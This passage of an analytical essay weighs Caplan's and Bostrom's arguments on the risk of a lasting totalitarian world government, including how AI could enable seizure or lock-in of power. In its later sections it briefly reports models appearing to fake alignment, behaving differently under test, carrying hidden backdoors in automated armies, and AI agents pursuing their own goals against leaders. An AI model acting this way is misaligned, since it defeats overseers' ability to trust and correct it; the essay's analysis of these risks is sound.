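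A totalitarian state can therefore survive two successions without ruling the world, and a leader can know about life in free countries without giving up the system. Hereditary rule probably helps, because a Kim who denounced his grandfather would undermine his own claim to rule, whereas Khrushchev could denounce Stalin and keep his job.

North Korea is compatible with Caplan's theory, since he expected an isolated state to last a few generations, and the country also has nuclear weapons. Communist Albania, his other example of isolation, fell in 1991 after 47 years. North Korea's survival so far shows that comparison with the outside world does not always wear down the leadership, but it cannot show whether a regime could resist for centuries.

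Surveillance alone doesn't explain North Korea's survival. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, compared the number of people per member of the internal security services:

| Country | People per security officer | Including informants |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea (2012) | 124 | 40 |
| East Germany | 166 | 67 |
| Nazi Germany (Gestapo, about 1940) | 2,000 | – |
| Soviet Union | 5,830 | – |

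East Germany, which bordered a richer country with the same language, watched its people almost as closely as North Korea does, yet its regime collapsed. This supports Caplan's doubt that better surveillance would be enough to make totalitarian rule last. The Soviet figure is misleading, however, because it leaves out informants. Levitsky and Way put their number at roughly 11 million, about one in 25 people in the late Soviet population.

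### The death tolls

Caplan's figures of 20 million civilian deaths under the Soviets, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million under Mao come from books published in the 1990s. He warned that the comparison was uneven, because scholars could study most Nazi crimes from 1945 but had to wait until the 1990s for the Soviet evidence. He thought the true Soviet total was probably higher than the Nazi one.

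Later archival work suggests that Nazi Germany killed more non-combatants than Stalin's regime did. In 2011 the historian Timothy Snyder estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. His figures for Nazi Germany were about 11 million and 12 million. For China, the historian Frank Dikötter used Communist Party archives to estimate at least 45 million premature deaths in the Great Leap Forward, compared with Caplan's 30 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng put the number at about 36 million. Much of the disagreement is about which deaths to count, especially when a government causes a famine without intending to kill everyone who dies in it.

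Caplan's argument about stability requires only that Stalin and Mao kept power while their policies killed millions, which is true on any of these estimates. The exact totals matter for judging how bad a future totalitarian regime might be and which past regime was the worst.

### From three countries to the whole world

Three cases are weak evidence of what usually ends totalitarian regimes. If popular revolt ended half of them, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three independent regimes would all escape it, so the record Caplan describes would not be very surprising. The larger samples provide better evidence about dictatorships in general, but Greitens warns that the Nazi and Soviet regimes may be outliers among them.

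There has never been a world government, so claims about how long one would last are theoretical. A rough calculation shows how much more stable it would have to be than past revolutionary regimes to last a thousand years. If 71 per cent of those regimes last thirty years, and their risk of collapse is the same every year, that risk is about 1.1 per cent a year. At that rate, a regime has about a one in 90,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a one-in-four chance, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.14 per cent, roughly an eighth of the revolutionary regimes' rate.

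The risk would not be constant, and a world state would face no foreign invasion, so the improvement is conceivable. But a totalitarian party might take over a world government from within, as the Nazis took over Germany. Such a regime would not have come out of the kind of revolutionary war that, according to Levitsky and Way, makes regimes unusually durable. It would also have to remain totalitarian for all that time, not just stay in power.

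### What Caplan's probabilities imply

At the end of his chapter, Caplan estimates the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also says how the estimate would change under four conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
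| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

With these numbers, Caplan can put the probability of a single world country, *p*, at no more than 20 per cent. Worlds with a single country contribute 0.25 × *p* to his overall estimate of 5 per cent, and this contribution cannot exceed the total. So 0.25 × *p* ≤ 0.05, which gives *p* ≤ 0.20.

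Caplan's *p* should be close to 20 per cent. A world totalitarian government almost always means that only one country is left, so nearly all of the 5 per cent must come from single-country worlds. The main exception is a world regime that leaves some countries independent in name, which may be what the 0.1 per cent allows for. His estimate is therefore roughly a 20 per cent chance of one country multiplied by a 25 per cent chance that lasting totalitarian rule follows. Someone who accepts the 25 per cent but gives a single country only a 4 per cent chance would get 1 per cent overall.

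The 250-fold jump in risk, from 0.1 to 25 per cent, is a weaker warning against world government than it looks, because most of it follows from how the terms are defined. If the number of countries never falls, a world government is almost impossible, whether totalitarian or democratic, so the low figure does little to explain what causes tyranny.

The 25 per cent also covers every way in which the world might become one country, including conquest by a power that is already totalitarian. Suppose that conquest accounts for a fifth of these cases and leads to lasting totalitarian rule 65 per cent of the time, while peaceful union does so only 15 per cent of the time. The average is still 25 per cent (0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 15), but the risk from peaceful union is much lower. Caplan expects any world government to begin peacefully, so he would presumably give conquest a smaller share.

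Deciding not to create a democratic world government would not guarantee the 0.1 per cent either, because somebody might still conquer the world. To measure the danger of creating one, Caplan would need to estimate the chance of lasting totalitarianism if people create it and if they decide not to, but his chapter gives neither estimate.

Part of the difference between the 3 and 10 per cent figures for genetic screening could reflect the kind of government that each condition implies, rather than what the government does with the technology. Governments that let parents keep their reproductive freedom probably respect other freedoms too, while a government that regulates screening extensively may already be more controlling.

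Caplan offers the numbers to make disagreements clearer, and he admits that they involve guesswork. On his blog Bet On It, he wrote that the scenario was worth thinking about but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He said that readers who feared for their own future because of the chapter were taking him too seriously.

### A separate estimate for the next century

80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next hundred years by multiplying three probabilities:

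- There is a 25 per cent chance that future technology, particularly AI, will make it possible to entrench a regime permanently.
- If so, there is a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group will try to do it.
- If someone tries, there is a 5 per cent chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The result is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.3 per cent. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three inputs, and small changes to them compound. If each were twice as large, the result would be eight times as large, at 2.5 per cent.

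The second number looks low. Many dictators have tried to rule for as long as possible, and 80,000 Hours itself mentions that Kim Il-sung spent public money on research into longer life. If the technology existed for decades, at least one ruler would very likely try to use it. Raising this number to 90 per cent gives a total of about 1.1 per cent. But if many rulers tried, the average attempt might be less likely to succeed.

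Caplan's 5 per cent and 80,000 Hours' 0.3 per cent are estimates for different events, although they seem close when Caplan's is spread evenly over ten centuries, at about 0.5 per cent per century. Caplan's estimate is for a government of the whole world that lasts at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours also includes a regime that entrenches itself indefinitely in one large country, and its calculation depends on new technology arriving within the century.

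An even spread doesn't fit Caplan's expectations either. He thinks world government is unlikely in the near future and more likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries, so he would presumably put the probability for the next hundred years at well below 0.5 per cent.

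## Where Bostrom and Caplan disagree: how a world government would arise and what AI changes

Bostrom and Caplan agree that nothing outside a bad world government could correct it. They disagree about whether creating a democratic world government would make a bad one more or less likely. Caplan describes the disagreement in a footnote to his chapter.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system of separate states does. Caplan answers that major moves towards world government "will happen either democratically or not at all". But he thinks that once a democratic world government exists, there is "at least a modest probability" that it becomes totalitarian, and no free country would be left as a safety valve.

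Bostrom's note on singletons also describes an undemocratic route, in which one nation or bloc uses a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan finds this highly implausible because he thinks modern communications would prevent the first mover from keeping its monopoly long enough to do this.

### Decay against seizure

Let *D* be the probability that a democratic world government decays into lasting totalitarian rule. Let *S* be the probability that, if nobody creates such a government, someone seizes world power and imposes lasting totalitarian rule. If a democratic world government could prevent every seizure, it would be the safer choice whenever *D* is smaller than *S*.

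Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 5 per cent. Creating the government then multiplies the risk by five if *S* is 1 per cent, but halves it if *S* is 10 per cent. A "modest" chance of decay is consistent with both cases, so Caplan's reply works only if *S* is small. He bases his argument that it is small on his claim about monopolies.

For Bostrom's suggestion to work, *S* must be large, and the world government must also exist before the breakthrough and be strong enough to stop a laboratory or an army from exploiting it. If the government stopped only half of all seizures, the 10 per cent risk of seizure would fall to 5 per cent, but the 5 per cent risk of decay would cancel the gain.

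The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who builds on Caplan's chapter in an essay for the Cato Institute, gives reasons to think decay is likely. Most people have lived in a stable liberal democracy only briefly or not at all, so he compares the world's average political development to Germany's in 1933 or Russia's in 1917. A federal constitution might restrain the central government, but central governments tend to gain power in crises.

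Somin imagines a world democracy with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that it becomes one within a century is about 63 per cent. Somin gives 37 per cent, but that is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99 to the power of 100). *D* would be much lower than 63 per cent, because most dictatorships are not totalitarian and many do not last.

*Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about the same history. Its author has the impression that dictatorships are not very stable and that a severe turn for the worse becomes unlikely after the first few generations of leaders, but calls this a very informal picture. If it is right, a world government would face most of the danger of decay early on.

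### How the world might unite

Bostrom supports his singleton hypothesis partly by extending a long trend. Human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, which now belong to regional alliances and international organisations. A singleton could be the next step. But the trend has not been steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The trend could also stop at a few large blocs.

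Bostrom also thinks support for a singleton could grow if the coordination problems it might solve become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But neither organisation could tax people or overrule a great power, so even those wars did not bring the world close to a singleton.

Caplan takes the European Union as his model. When he wrote, its members had moved "perhaps half-way to regional government" without conquest. He argues that when a bloc trades freely inside and puts up barriers to outsiders, other countries have a reason to form their own blocs. Economic unions then tend to become political ones, and the rival unions might eventually merge. Britain has since left the European Union, which shows that integration can also be reversed.

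Like Bostrom, Caplan expects shared dangers to push countries together. He describes how this might happen with the environment. Governments find it hopeless to negotiate a unanimous treaty for every problem, so they sign one treaty that covers them all and put economic pressure on the hold-outs. The global agency that enforces the treaty ends up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental policy affects the whole economy. Caplan thinks this would make world government substantially more likely, but not inevitable.

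Bostrom and Caplan therefore differ mainly over sudden unification. Bostrom thinks an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up, without needing anyone's consent.

### Whether anyone could keep a lead in AI

The history of nuclear weapons gives Caplan some support. The United States was the only country that had them from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Caplan notes how quickly Stalin obtained the bomb by making it the Soviet economy's overriding priority. This shows that a monopoly can be short, but the American government was not trying to rule the world, and a ruthless government might have been able to exploit the same monopoly.

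AI in late 2026 also fits Caplan's premise, because nobody has a monopoly on it. Several American companies have models of similar ability, and the best Chinese models are only months behind.

However, a leading developer's advantage may be larger than the gap between released models suggests. The developer can keep its best system for its own research, and a competitor with an equally good model may have too few chips to run as many copies. Modern communications spread ideas quickly, but a country that learns how a system works still has to build the chip factories, power stations and weapons.

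AI could also make a short lead matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the normal pace, a country six months ahead would have the equivalent of a five-year lead.

They also show how a lead could widen without any further advantage. Suppose economies A and B follow the same growth path, but A is one period ahead. If both grow at the same constant rate, A stays the same number of times larger than B. But if growth keeps accelerating, so that B's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²) and A's is e^((*t*+1)²), A is e^(2*t*+1) times larger than B. That is about 20 times when *t* is 1 and about 150 times when *t* is 2, even though B is still only one period behind.

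This model leaves out copying. B might steal or buy A's technology, which would shorten A's lead. A country with a much larger economy also cannot safely conquer one with nuclear weapons unless it finds a defence against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to attack while it still can. An attempt to seize the world might therefore lead to a devastating war without creating a singleton.

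The leading country could try less open methods, such as buying up scarce minerals or building huge solar farms on the high seas and in space. A seizure of power could also begin inside that country. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how politicians, company insiders or hackers might take control of an automated army, perhaps through a hidden backdoor. If the coup's leaders then used the country's lead to dominate the world, the resulting world government would not have had the democratic beginning that Caplan expects.

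Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that early leads usually last. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Markets encourage people to invent substitutes, and a democratic government can break up a company that becomes too powerful. This is more reassuring about companies than about countries, because no higher authority could break up the American government the way it broke up Standard Oil.

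Caplan is right that technological monopolies tend to be short, and AI has not produced one so far. But "highly implausible" is too strong for a technology that could speed up its own development. A lead only has to last long enough for its owner to make it permanent, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

### How AI could keep a regime's goals in force

AI could raise *D* as well as *S*. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the major powers might agree to stronger global governance to manage rapid technological change and avoid a race. This would be the kind of peaceful route Caplan expects, but AI could then make the resulting constitution extremely hard to change.

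The physicist Jess Riedel defines lock-in using Bostrom's term "singleton". *What is lock in* reports that he regards values as locked in if there is a singleton based on artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose values do not change over time. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A lasting totalitarian world state would need both control of the world and goals that survive its founder, and Caplan's succession problem concerns whether those goals would survive.

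In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it much easier to preserve values indefinitely, partly because software can stay exactly the same while people change. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a regime that stores a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Even centuries later, each copy would start with the same loyalties as the original, whereas a human successor can turn against a former leader, as Khrushchev did when he denounced Stalin after serving him for years.

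The same method could replace the soldiers and officials that even dictators depend on. Automated forces would follow every order to suppress protests, so a regime would no longer need each generation of officers to be as ruthless as the last.

In a world of competing states, a regime that relied on an old AI model would fall behind rivals with newer ones, but a world regime would have no rivals and could keep the same model forever. This applies Caplan's argument about stagnation to software instead of a party elite.

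Such a plan could fail for several reasons. The regime would first have to build a truly loyal model, and there is no widely accepted method for doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early experiments in which language models appeared to fake having the goals their developers wanted. In a February interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom says that frontier models can work out that they may have reason to behave differently in a test than in actual use. Any hidden flaw in a model would also be present in every copy the regime made of it.

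The founder would also have to decide whom the AI should obey. If it obeys whoever holds the top office, a reformer who inherits the office can order it to end the terror, and the succession problem returns. If it obeys only the founder's recorded wishes, no successor can change course, but the AI must interpret them in situations the founder never imagined. A ruler who wanted to stay free to change his mind might put off this commitment until it was too late.

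Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents may have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders they serve. They mainly object that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for one to arise if liberal democracies develop AGI, because elections, separated powers and individual rights work against it. This is a good reason to question how easily anyone could seize the world, but it is less reassuring about a world government, which would already have the dominance that lock-in requires.

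Goldstein and Salib would rather adapt liberal institutions than design radically new ones. If every AI agent had a vote, whoever could pay for the most copies could buy an election, so they suggest that a constitution could cap the AIs' combined share of the vote, limit their reproduction, or deny votes to AIs that merely carry out their owners' wishes. They also imagine a future federation with less demanding rules at its wider levels. Such reforms might reduce the risk of a seizure of power without creating a strong world government, but Goldstein and Salib do not explain how to deal with a leading power that is not a liberal democracy.

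Bostrom and Caplan also disagree about surveillance. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Caplan thinks better surveillance would add little to a regime's lifespan. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bostrom includes reliable lie detection under surveillance, and a lie detector could expose the secret sceptics inside the party whom Caplan considers the real threat to a regime. Bostrom also thinks wider use of cryptography could make a strongly centralised singleton harder to form.

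### Totalitarianism against other catastrophes

Caplan recognises that a world government might be worth having, even if it raised the risk of totalitarianism, if it prevented something equally bad. But he fears that people will misjudge this trade-off. He argues that totalitarianism becomes more likely whenever large movements believe that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. For example, extreme pessimism about the environment could be used to justify a "Green totalitarianism". The scenario that scares him most is one where exaggerated fears of doom lead to a world government that turns out to be the catastrophe.

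Caplan concedes that a slight risk of tyranny would be worth taking if humanity were "really doomed without decisive action". But he thinks people have usually underrated moderation and inaction. Many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich, while many that waged "total war" on it starved. This comparison does not carry over well to sudden disasters, because a country can correct a bad policy on poverty but may have no second chance after an engineered pandemic. Caplan also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case even a small risk of it would matter a great deal.

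In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world greatly improves its ability to police individuals and to make states cooperate. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the hypothesis, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

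In one of Bostrom's scenarios, "easy nukes", anyone can make a city-destroying weapon from common materials such as glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the attackers covers only 0.3 of one power, or about 7.5 per cent of the range.

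States would therefore have to catch nearly everyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom imagines that all citizens wear a "freedom tag", a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year.

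Perfect policing at home would not help if states were the danger. In another scenario, new weapons let a state destroy its enemies without fear of retaliation, so every state has a strong incentive to strike first. Bostrom thinks only effective global governance could reliably solve this kind of problem.

Bostrom does not conclude that the world should adopt either measure. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing in the paper about their downsides, and that readers should not infer that the objections are weak. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he adds that the strength of this reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Caplan's chapter describes one downside that Bostrom leaves out, which is that a single authority that could watch everyone would be very useful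 to a totalitarian party that captured it.

Bostrom's and Caplan's positions are therefore compatible in principle. Both would accept some risk of tyranny to avoid near-certain destruction, but not if the threat of destruction were exaggerated. They disagree about how likely each outcome is.

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) thinks the fear of "hypothetical totalitarianism" distracts from the harm that weak global institutions already do. He points out that the World Health Organization told countries to report outbreaks within 24 hours but could not enforce the rule. He wants a standing United Nations army and international controls on equipment that could produce dangerous pathogens.

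Hughes supports his case by claiming life in Somalia without a government was worse for the average person than the worst of Stalin's rule. Even if this is true, most people today, unlike those Somalis, live under a government. He also acknowledges that between a quarter and a half of the world lives under some form of authoritarian rule, and that a representative global body would have to include those regimes. This makes Somin's worry about decay more serious.

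In reply to arguments like Hughes's, Somin argues that a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement. Each is so large that the arrangement would collapse without it, so none can expect to benefit from the others' efforts while doing nothing. He cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which greatly reduced the pollution that damages the ozone layer. He also warns that a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could use them on a rebellious city without fear of retaliation.

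Somin's solution suits dangers that only a few countries can create. It would work much less well for easy nukes, because one country that failed to police its citizens could endanger all the others. He admits he cannot rule out that some grave danger will require a world government.

In February 2026, Bostrom did not think the world had reached that point. He told his interviewer that AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation. But he expected rapid developments and listed the use of AI to run totalitarian regimes among the risks. His website describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off".

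In the same interview, he favoured more cooperation between the major powers and suggested a modest first step. If Chinese investors bought shares in American AI companies and Americans bought shares in Chinese ones, each side would gain from the other's success and have less reason to race. This would not require a world government, but the shares would protect their owners only if the winning country still respected foreigners' property.
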